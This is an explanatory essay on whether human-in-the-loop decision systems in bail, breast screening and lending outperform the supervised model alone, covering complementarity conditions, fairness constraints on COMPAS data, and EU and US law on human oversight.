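# Human-in-the-loop machine learning in high-stakes decisions: measuring its benefit against a supervised model alone

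## How people and models share a decision

Human-in-the-loop machine learning is the practice of keeping a person involved in a decision that a trained model could make by itself. Courts do this when they set bail, hospitals when they read scans, and banks when they grant loans. The hope is that a person and a model will make different mistakes, so that together they make fewer, or at least spread them more fairly. Whether they do depends on which ways of deciding are compared, and bail is a convenient example.

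In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first court appearance decides whether an arrested person leaves on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or must put down cash. The judge has to predict whether the person will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial, and can do so with or without a model. The county's model, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to produce three risk scores, which a fixed formula turns into a recommendation of signature bond or cash. If the court always followed the recommendation, the model alone would be deciding. If the judge reads the recommendation and then rules, the two form a joint system, meaning a person and a model that decide together.

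Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared all three, using interim data from a trial that showed judges the recommendation in a random subset of 1,891 cases. Judges who did not see it agreed with it 69.9% of the time anyway; judges who did see it agreed 75.5% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreements ran one way, with the formula recommending cash and the judge granting a signature bond. Seeing the recommendation left the judges' error rate where it was. The formula alone did worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, and it tended to demand cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. (Nobody observes what a person held to cash bail would have done on a signature bond, so the comparison with the formula alone yields a range of possible values, not a single number.)

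### Supervised learning

Most models in this field come from supervised learning, which fits a predictor to past cases whose outcomes are known. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, built a pretrial model this way. They started with US Department of Justice records on 151,461 felony defendants and, after cleaning, kept 47,141 adults whom courts had released, because the outcome can be observed only for released defendants. They labelled each case by whether the person missed court or was rearrested before trial, and about 30% had done at least one of these. The model used five features: age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear. A fitting algorithm searched for the combination of features that best reproduced the labels. Given a new defendant's five features, the fitted model returns the probability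 that the person will miss court or be rearrested before trial.

To turn a model's probability into a decision, someone has to choose the threshold above which the court detains a defendant or the clinic recalls a patient. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also wrongly flags more people. Vendors allow for this choice. For example, the breast-screening software tested in Aberdeen in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) came with four preset thresholds, ranging from one set to limit recalls to one set to limit missed cancers.

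Researchers then test the model on held-out cases that played no part in the fitting. A flexible model can come close to memorising the cases it learned from, so a high score on those cases proves little. Setting the threshold requires similar care. For the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) set the threshold on 6,625 older examinations from hospitals whose images the software's developers had not used, and fixed it before the first patient arrived. When a court or clinic takes such a model's output directly as the decision, the model is a supervised baseline.

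### Four arrangements

The simplest way to involve a person is to treat the model's output as advice. The model scores each case, and a person sees the score alongside the rest of the file and makes every decision. Dane County uses this arrangement. The model affects decisions only to the extent that people use its scores. Green and Chen cite research on Kentucky and Virginia, where judges often overrode recommendations to release and relied on the tool less over time, so pretrial release did not rise much or for long.

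Deferral instead divides the cases between the model and a person. The model scores every case. If it is confident enough, its output is final and nobody reviews it; otherwise, a person decides the case. Coverage is the share of cases the model settles without a person. The rule for passing cases on can be a simple confidence cutoff, or developers can train it along with the predictor. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes a German test of deferral, called "decision referral", on nearly 1.2 million mammograms. Not every routing scheme is deferral. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that in Sweden's MASAI screening trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and sent the 10s to two radiologists and all others to one. A radiologist read every scan, so coverage was zero.

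Under review with override, the model's decision takes effect unless a person watching stops or changes it. The difference from advice shows only when the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate, where the computer acts only if a person approves, from a switch, where it acts unless a person vetoes the decision, for example within a few minutes. If the person is inattentive, a gate holds everything up, while a switch lets everything through, including errors. (Baum and Laux would reserve "human in the loop" for the gate and call the switch "human on the loop", but "human in the loop" commonly covers both.) The reviewer's powers also matter. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses "trivial monitoring" for a setup in which the person can only halt the process, and so can block a bad answer but not supply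 a better one.

In the last arrangement, the person and the model each judge the case without seeing the other's view, and a fixed rule combines their answers. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse two such rules: flag the case if either one flags it, or flag it only if both do. Suppose a radiologist and a model each catch 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women, and their mistakes are unrelated. With "either", the pair misses a cancer only when both miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%, but clears only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of healthy women. With "both", the pair catches 64% of cancers and clears 99% of healthy women. "Both" tends to be more accurate when the disease is rare, and "either" when it is common. The assumption of unrelated mistakes is generous, since a scan that is hard for a radiologist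 may well be hard for a model.

Real systems mix these arrangements. British breast screening uses two human readers and sends disputed cases, or at some centres all proposed recalls, to a panel for arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's software on the records of 45,602 women, and had pairs of readers arbitrate with the software's output in front of them. So the study begins with independent judgments and ends with advice. Here is what each stage did:

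| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers, either flags | 55.7% | 91.3% |
| Two human readers, after arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |
| One reader plus software, either flags | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| One reader plus software, after arbitration | 49.2% | 96.8% |

The percentages of cancers caught look low because the count includes cancers found up to 39 months later. The software's early lead nearly disappeared at arbitration. The panels rejected many false alarms, as intended, but they also overruled 93 correct recalls by the software, 80 of them for cancers that routine screening had missed at the time.

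Each way of combining a person with AI therefore needs its own test. De Vries and colleagues assessed 17 workflows, some live and some simulated, on the same 10,889 women. When the software served as an extra reader and people reviewed whatever it alone had flagged, they found 11 more cancers with 6% more work. Replacing the second reader with the software wherever it agreed with the first reader would have cut the work by 44% but missed one cancer that routine reading caught.

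Baum and Laux note that computer scientists also use "human in the loop" to describe an annotator who repeatedly labels the training examples that a learning system selects as its most uncertain. Those labels shape the model, sometimes a great deal, but the annotator takes no part in later decisions about defendants or patients, so a model that learned from human labels and then decides by itself is still a model alone.

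### Errors, overall and by group

A positive decision flags someone, either as a reoffending risk in a bail case or as possibly having cancer in a scan. A false positive flags a person who would not have reoffended or does not have cancer. A false negative clears a person who would have reoffended or does have cancer. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. It treats the two errors as equally bad, though hardly anyone in a court or a hospital believes they are.

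The best-known counts for comparing groups come from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a commercial risk score called COMPAS. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), working for the news organisation ProPublica, matched scores to later criminal records. They counted a medium or high score as a flag, and a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years as reoffending.

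| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Selection rate: flagged, out of everyone | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate: flagged, out of those who did not reoffend | 44.8% | 23.5% |
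| False negative rate: not flagged, out of those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Accuracy was similar for the two groups, at 64% for Black and 67% for white defendants, but the types of error differed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to go unflagged. A difference between two groups in how often a given error occurs is called an error-rate gap. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling these data inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the gaps remain after it is corrected.

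The groups also differ in their base rate, the share who actually reoffended, so the measures conflict. A useful predictor with the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups will flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate, so it cannot also have equal selection rates. Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that if a flag means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, an imperfect predictor cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

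### Beating one baseline or both

A joint system may be "better" in the sense that it is right more often than the human alone, or in the stronger sense that it is right more often than either the human or the model alone. Campagner and colleagues write these conditions as probabilities. If X is the truth, H the human's judgment, A the algorithm's and F the final decision, the stronger claim requires both P(F = X) > P(H = X) and P(F = X) > P(A = X). Meeting both conditions is usually called complementarity.

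Much of the evidence cited for human-AI teams tests only the weaker claim, that they do at least as well as people working without AI. MASAI, a good trial, is a clear example. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates of cancers that surfaced between screenings as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. No group of women had their scans read by the software alone, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the radiologists improved on it. In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the joint system beat the formula on two of the outcomes but did no better than an unaided judge.

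ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to a full comparison. Among the same 55,581 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers, the software found 246, and one radiologist plus the software found 261. The higher combined total suggests that the radiologist and the software complement each other, but the "AI alone" result also depended on human judgment. Two radiologists discussed every scan the software flagged and decided whether to recall the woman.

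Outside medicine, recent results are mostly modest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, got 69.3% accuracy from combining people and AI, against 68.9% for the AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports more room for improvement. Groups of people were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items, so a perfect rule for choosing whom to trust would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but none of the methods tested did so consistently. In a stock-ordering experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), however, people working with a language model scored about 10% above the better of the two baselines, though both baselines already had help from a conventional ordering algorithm.

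These results are all averages, and average performance can improve while one group's errors get worse. Warren and colleagues saw no notable differences by age, ethnicity or deprivation, but 25 of their 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers, and gaps measured on small groups are noisy. Evaluating a joint system therefore means finding out whether it beats both the human alone and the model alone, and for which groups.

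## Why the model alone is the comparison, and which model to use

Psychologists were comparing human judgment with formulas long before machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, on whether a clinician's judgment or a formula fitted to past cases better predicts what a person will do. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, predicting outcomes such as success in training, reoffending on parole and recovery from psychosis. The clinicians were clearly more accurate in at most one of these studies.

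Later reviews mostly agreed. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, the clinician was substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the two were close in the rest. Experience did not help the clinicians much, and they did worse relative to the formula when they had interviewed the person.

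Meehl also saw where a person could still help. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but any sensible person would override it because the professor almost certainly won't go.

It is hard to tell a fact that should reverse the forecast, such as a broken leg, from a hunch. A 90% chance that the professor goes out means odds of nine to one, so a new fact should reverse the forecast only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. A broken leg easily meets that test. If looking tired is three times as common among those who stay at home, the odds that a tired professor goes out are still three to one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*,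 concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions and reverse more correct forecasts than incorrect ones.

### What the person adds

One of the studies they describe, by Leli and Filskov, gives all three figures needed to judge a joint system. The task was to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A formula got 83% of new cases right. Experienced clinicians got 58% right alone and 75% when they could see the formula's answer.

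Compared with the human alone, the joint system looks like a triumph, with a gain of 17 points. But the gain has two parts. Write H for the accuracy of the human alone, M for the model alone and J for the joint system:

J − H = (M − H) + (J − M)

The formula alone scored 25 points higher than the clinicians alone, but clinicians using the formula lost 8 of those points, leaving a gain of 17. A hospital that has the formula can get 83% without consulting a clinician, so the clinicians' contribution is J − M, which here is −8 points. When the human and model together beat the human alone, this shows only that the model's advantage over the human was larger than whatever was lost by involving the human.

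When a person can override a model, J − M is the share of cases in which the person corrects a wrong recommendation, minus the share in which the person replaces a right one with a wrong one. A hospital could calculate this from its records if it kept the model's original output and later learned the outcome.

Even careful researchers often use the easier comparison. Green and Chen propose three standards for people who use algorithms, and the one on accuracy requires only that people predict better with the algorithm than without it. Almost every version of their experiment met this standard. They also cite earlier work in which people who saw an algorithm's advice still did worse than the algorithm alone. This result, like the clinicians', would meet Green and Chen's accuracy standard.

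### Which model

The natural baseline is an ordinary supervised model, trained to be as accurate as possible. Courts and hospitals can use it to see what would happen if they removed the person and changed nothing else. But researchers have much freedom in building this model, and a weak one makes the person's contribution look larger than it is.

Researchers can have good reasons for using a weak baseline. Green and Chen wanted to know how people use the kind of risk score that courts already have, so they built a five-feature model to resemble those scores and did not try for the best one possible. However, a joint system that beat their model might still lose to a better one. COMPAS, the commercial score used in Broward County, is also a weak baseline. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, put its ceiling at about 65% accuracy, roughly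 what people with no criminal justice expertise achieve. A deliberately weak rule, such as calling everyone low risk, is still worth reporting as a floor, because beating a model that barely outperforms such a rule means little.

The judge may also have more information than the model. A judge reads the police report, hears from the lawyers and sees the defendant, while the model may get only age and criminal record. If the joint system outperforms the model, the judge may have better judgment or may just know more. Dawes, Faust and Meehl therefore wanted the human and the model to work from the same data. Evaluators can do this by coding what is in the judge's file and training a second model on it. If the joint system does no better than this second model, the court could have gained as much by giving the model more facts. If it still does better, the judge is either weighing the facts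 better or using facts that are hard to code, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

But more information does not always make a fairer test. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite an example from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel in which two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer crimes, because the police there catch a larger share of crimes. Adding the neighbourhood to the model would improve its forecast of arrests but worsen its forecast of crimes.

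Claims about fairness can also be tested against a fairness-constrained model. If a joint system has a smaller error-rate gap between groups than the ordinary model, the developers could perhaps have narrowed the gap by changing the model, without human review. The computer scientist Emily Black and colleagues argue that almost any prediction problem has many models of about equal accuracy, some of which treat groups more evenly than others. If they are right, human review should be credited only with the fairness gains that a better choice of model could not have achieved.

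### Does a fairness constraint cost accuracy?

The more accuracy a model loses to fairness constraints, the easier it is for a human-in-the-loop system to outperform it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this loss is overstated. They tested two constraints on the COMPAS data. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, and equalized odds requires the same false positive and false negative rates in each group.

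Accuracy here means agreement with COMPAS's own high or low rating, because the main dataset does not record who reoffended. Under demographic parity, it fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black defendants and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else, but a model that disagrees with COMPAS can still be right about who reoffends.

They then used two-year follow-up data on arrests. The published counts cover 1,244 people, 441 of whom were rearrested, and are a better test. Each constrained model can be compared with its own unconstrained version. The last row shows a rule that flags nobody.

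| | Accuracy | Rearrested but not flagged (of 441) | Flagged but not rearrested (of 803) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, first pair | 74.2% | 231 | 90 |
| Demographic parity | 65.9% | 421 | 3 |
| Unconstrained, second pair | 76.5% | 151 | 141 |
| Equalized odds | 75.9% | 261 | 39 |
| Everyone called low risk | 64.5% | 441 | 0 |

The demographic parity model barely differs from a rule that flags nobody. It classified 1,221 of the 1,244 people as low risk and got only 17 more cases right than that rule would. It made the groups even by flagging almost no one in either, which lowered accuracy by eight points.

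The equalized odds model is much better evidence for their view. It made only eight more mistakes than its unconstrained version, with 102 fewer false alarms and 110 more misses. Among people who were not rearrested, the unconstrained model wrongly flagged 26.7% of Black defendants and 10.1% of others. The constrained model wrongly flagged 7.5% and 2.7%, which reduced the gap from about 17 points to 5. The gap in missed rearrests shrank much less, from 26 points to 21, so the model did not achieve equalized odds on these defendants. It also caught only 180 of the people who were rearrested, while the unconstrained model caught 290. Whether the drop in false alarms is worth the extra misses depends on how bad each error is.

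Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rest most of their case on a different argument. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, particularly a violent one, but the data record who was arrested, and police arrest Black people more readily. They are right that a model that gets worse at predicting arrests has not necessarily got worse at predicting crime. They also say that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased should expect a fairness constraint not to reduce accuracy in predicting actual reoffending, because the constraint corrects the bias. This does not follow, because demographic parity equalizes the groups' flagging rates whether bias in arrests explains all of the difference between them or only a tenth of it.

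The counts give a rough idea of how much bias there must be for their argument to hold. Suppose the unconstrained model in the first pair also flagged everyone whom the parity model flagged. The two models then disagree about 277 people, of whom 190 were rearrested and 87 were not. For the parity model to be at least as accurate about actual crime, at least 52 of those 190, or more than a quarter, must have been arrested without having committed a crime. If any of the 87 committed crimes that the police missed, more than 52 must have been.

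If only violent crime counts, a quarter is easy to believe, since many arrests are for lesser offences. But a rule that flags nobody would then also appear highly accurate. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of performance when the outcome is rare, so it gives little reason to choose the parity model.

So a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy a lot or very little, and whether a joint system looks better than a model alone can depend on which model is used. Suppose judges with a risk score reached 75% accuracy on these 1,244 people, with a ten-point gap in wrongful flags. They would be 1.5 points less accurate than the unconstrained model in the second pair, but their gap would be nearly seven points smaller, which many people would consider a good trade. The equalized odds model, however, is more accurate than the judges and has a smaller gap. Compared with the demographic parity model,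 the judges would be nine points more accurate but much less even-handed. Anyone claiming a fairness gain should compare the joint system with at least the unconstrained and equalized odds models, and ideally report the accuracy-fairness frontier, which is the smallest gap a model alone can reach at each level of accuracy.

### Objections to the baseline

Arrest records bias every comparison that uses them in favour of the model. A model trained on arrests learns patterns in policing as well as in defendants' behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. A judge who knows this may discount a string of possession charges. If the defendant is then arrested for possession again, the judge will be scored as wrong and the model as right.

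Lending has a similar problem. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, who trained a model on lenders' past approvals and refusals. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 points to 1.5, but accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and 15 points for Black applicants. Accuracy here meant agreement with the lenders' past decisions. The data did not include who repaid, so we can't tell from these figures whether the extra loans were bad.

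This objection is serious, but dropping the model alone from the comparison would not answer it, because the human alone and the joint system are scored with the same records. It is better to use outcomes that depend less on police discretion, such as missed court dates, and to calculate how much bias would reverse the result, as with the 277 people above. If a small bias would reverse it, the comparison is weak evidence.

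The model alone can serve as a baseline even if the law forbids letting it decide, or if nobody could be held accountable when it did. Measuring its performance does not commit anyone to using it. The Dane County researchers worked out how the bail formula would have performed on its own, although no court had let it decide. Where the law requires a person to decide, the comparison can show legislators how much that requirement raises or lowers accuracy. Accountability is a fair reason to put a person in charge, but a weak one if that person cannot realistically spot the model's mistakes and is blamed for them anyway.

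People also do more in these decisions than predict outcomes. Green and Chen point to procedural justice, the idea that a decision should be consistent, correctable and ethical as well as accurate. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists roles that people might play. They may correct errors, bias and decisions that don't fit the particular case. They may also give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, take responsibility for the result, keep things running when the system fails, or slow the process down.

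A joint system could be worth having for these purposes even if it were slightly less accurate, but each purpose needs its own evidence. An agency that keeps caseworkers so that claimants can contest decisions should be able to show how many claimants did so and how often a caseworker changed the result. It might also find that a good appeal process gives claimants a better way to contest decisions than a caseworker who looks briefly at every file. On consistency, which is also on Green and Chen's list, the model alone probably does better than the joint system.

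Crootof and colleagues warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice something an algorithm does badly, add a person who is supposed to do it well, and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. But the pair may also have new problems. Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to say what the person is for, and then to regulate the whole system.

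### What the law requires

European law follows this advice only to a limited extent. Article 14 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For some biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

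Under amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026, these duties will not start until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and welfare benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

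Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but does not require proof that they do it well. A provider could meet every item with a clear screen, a training course and a stop button, even if the overseers made the decisions worse. The article does not describe a test of results, though the word "effectively" could be read to imply one.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* explains. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The obvious way to avoid the restriction is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

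The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied that person's score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court disagreed. According to the National Law Review, a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU left a German court to decide whether national law provides a valid exception. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling relied on a factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

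The court looked at what the bank's staff actually did, which is more than Article 14 requires. But it asked how much they relied on the score, and did not need to ask whether they were right when they overruled it. A loan officer who overruled the score at random would make the bank look less dependent on it while making its lending worse.

Article 22 may change. EDRi, a digital rights campaign group, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft by national governments no longer contained a proposal to weaken the article. The wider package of amendments was still under negotiation in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

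In the United States, the best-known ruling comes from Wisconsin, which includes Dane County. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and any report with a score must carry written warnings, including one that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders too high. The court did not ask for evidence that judges who read the warnings use the scores better.

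### Oversight without evidence

These laws are typical of policies on human oversight. Ben Green, who co-authored the experiments above, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule an algorithm, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that all of them depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that research gives little reason to think they can. Worse, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, because human involvement reassures the public and provides a person to take the blame.

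Green's first point needs some qualification. Much of the research was done in laboratories, and Green and Chen caution that their participants were laypeople, whose behaviour may differ from that of judges. In the later Dane County trial, judges beat the formula on two outcomes, but seeing its recommendation did not help them, so the trial gives little support for combining the two. Green's second point, about false reassurance, applies even if people are useful, as long as nobody has checked whether they are.

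In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, by analogy with greenwashing, to mean using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does. They trace the loop to control engineering, where sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can take over. A loan decision has no such loop, because the information comes from many places and the decision does not go back to them. *Humanwashing* accepts the phrase for systems that keep learning from human feedback, but points out that this kind of loop was never meant to provide oversight.

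Their paper has no new data, and its argument about incentives matters more than its argument about metaphors. If a law covers only fully automated decisions, a company has a reason to put a person somewhere in the process and to be vague about the details. Wilson and colleagues make this criticism of the GDPR and of a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which has since been withdrawn. The SCHUFA ruling partly closes this loophole, but only where someone can show how heavily the decision-makers rely on the score.

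They suggest asking how the person affects decisions and what evidence there is for it, and suspecting humanwashing if no effect is evident. The question is good, but the suspicion is slightly hasty, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, and a person may be there to hear appeals. Their main evidence that the effect is often negative is Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

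Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case. For a bail score, the evidence would have to include a comparison of judges who use the score with the score alone.

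## When a person's corrections improve on the model

The joint system's accuracy minus the model's, J − M, equals the share of cases in which a person corrects the model's error minus the share in which the person replaces the model's right answer with a wrong one.

Campagner and colleagues compiled such counts for seven clinical experiments, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and then made a final diagnosis. Two of the seven had opposite results. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated model. In the other, 21 endoscopists classified growths in 504 video clips of the bowel with advice from a real diagnostic tool.

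| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Human alone, correct | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Model alone, correct | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Joint system, correct | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| Rescued (model wrong, final decision right) | 203 | 1,199 |
| Spoiled (model right, final decision wrong) | 249 | 424 |
| Joint system minus model | −3.0 points | +7.3 points |

The radiologists changed 46 more of the model's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, a net loss of 3% of 1,548 answers. They still scored one point higher than they had unaided. The endoscopists corrected 775 more answers than they made wrong, and they did better than both the model and their own unaided judgment.

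The radiologists corrected 66% of the model's 306 wrong answers, while the endoscopists corrected only 42% of 2,865. But the radiologists also changed 20% of the model's right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.5% for the endoscopists. A hospital that counted only the errors its staff corrected would think the radiologists had done better.

How selective must a person be? Suppose the model is right in a share *m* of cases, and the person overrides a share *r* of its wrong answers and a share *s* of its right ones. Then

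J − M = (1 − m)r − ms

This is positive only if r/s is greater than m/(1 − m). If the model is right 80% of the time, the person must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio must exceed nine for a model that is right 90% of the time, and nineteen for one that is right 95% of the time. The radiologists had a ratio of 3.3 and needed 4.1, while the endoscopists had 7.6 and needed 2.7. So people who improve on one model's decisions may make a more accurate model's decisions worse, even if they have lost no skill.

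### The condition for beating both

Campagner and colleagues state the requirement as a condition they call Human Correction. Take the cases where the person first disagreed with the model and kept to their own answer. Human Correction holds if the model was wrong in more than half of them. In symbols, with X, H, A and F again standing for the truth, the human's own judgment, the algorithm's and the final decision:

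Pr(A ≠ X | F = H ≠ A) > ½

When the model disagreed with them, the radiologists kept their own answer 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases (46%), so they failed the test. The endoscopists kept theirs 1,205 times and were right in 954 (79%).

Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for complementarity if the model alone is more accurate than the human alone, and if any answer the two agree on becomes the final decision. Under the second assumption, the final decision can differ from the model's only where the person has kept to a different answer. Human Correction then means that these differences fix more errors than they introduce, which is exactly when the joint system is more accurate than the model. By the first assumption, it is then also more accurate than the human.

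When the human is more accurate than the model, Human Correction still makes the joint system more accurate than the model, but not necessarily more accurate than the human. To outperform the human, the joint system also needs the person to be right more often than not when switching to the model's answer. The endoscopists were more accurate than their tool, and they also met this condition, since 827 of their 1,367 switches were from a wrong answer to a right one.

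The endoscopists did not satisfy the second assumption, however. In 245 cases both they and the tool were wrong at first but the final diagnosis was right, and in 173 cases both were right at first but the final diagnosis was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment in more detail, which helps to explain these changes. The endoscopists could answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong, and they saw the tool's advice in a second session at least two weeks after the first, so some of their answers would probably have changed even without the advice. Campagner and colleagues have a more general theorem for such data, which adds the net effect of these cases to both comparisons, and the endoscopists still pass both.

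A bigger worry is that Berger and colleagues put the tool's accuracy at 79%, not 73%. If they are right, the endoscopists improved on the tool by about one percentage point rather than seven.

The joint system beat both baselines in three of the seven experiments, and in each of these the clinicians were more accurate than the model to begin with. In the other four, the model was more accurate and Human Correction failed. In all four failures, clinicians who had been right kept their answer at least 84% of the time when the model disagreed, but clinicians who had been wrong when the model was right switched only 16% to 41% of the time. These counts suggest that the problem was clinicians rarely accepting the model's corrections. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it.

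### Shared evidence

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, where a doctor and a model each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If the doctor flags a patient without a model's opinion, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the model also flags the patient, and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's, the chance rises to 83%. The two opinions together might therefore justify a risky treatment that neither would justify alone.

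Now suppose the doctor and the model flagged the patient because of the same shadow on the same X-ray, and the model used no other evidence. The model's flag adds no information, so the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the model as an independent second opinion will put the chance at 83%. The mistake of treating sources as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect.

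Amin and colleagues work out when the mistake outweighs the value of the model's advice. In their framework, the person and the model each estimate an unknown number from a set of cues, such as test results. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. The precision of an estimate, τ, is one divided by the variance of its error. The person knows how precise each estimate is and weights them accordingly, but ignores the overlap. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, the average squared errors are:

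- human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- model alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- joint system: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The second term in the last line is the loss due to the overlap. The table below sets τ₀ and τ_H to 1 and assumes that the person already has two-thirds of the model's cues. Lower numbers are better.

| Model's precision | Human alone | Model alone | Joint system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 |
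| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 |

The weakest model makes the person slightly less accurate, because it mostly repeats what the person already knows and the person counts that information twice. The strongest model helps the person, but the pair is less accurate than that model alone. The pair does better than either the person or the model alone only if the model's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the person's. Even a weak model helps if the overlap is below one half. If the overlap is above three-quarters, with these values of τ₀ and τ_H, any model good enough to help the person would do better alone.

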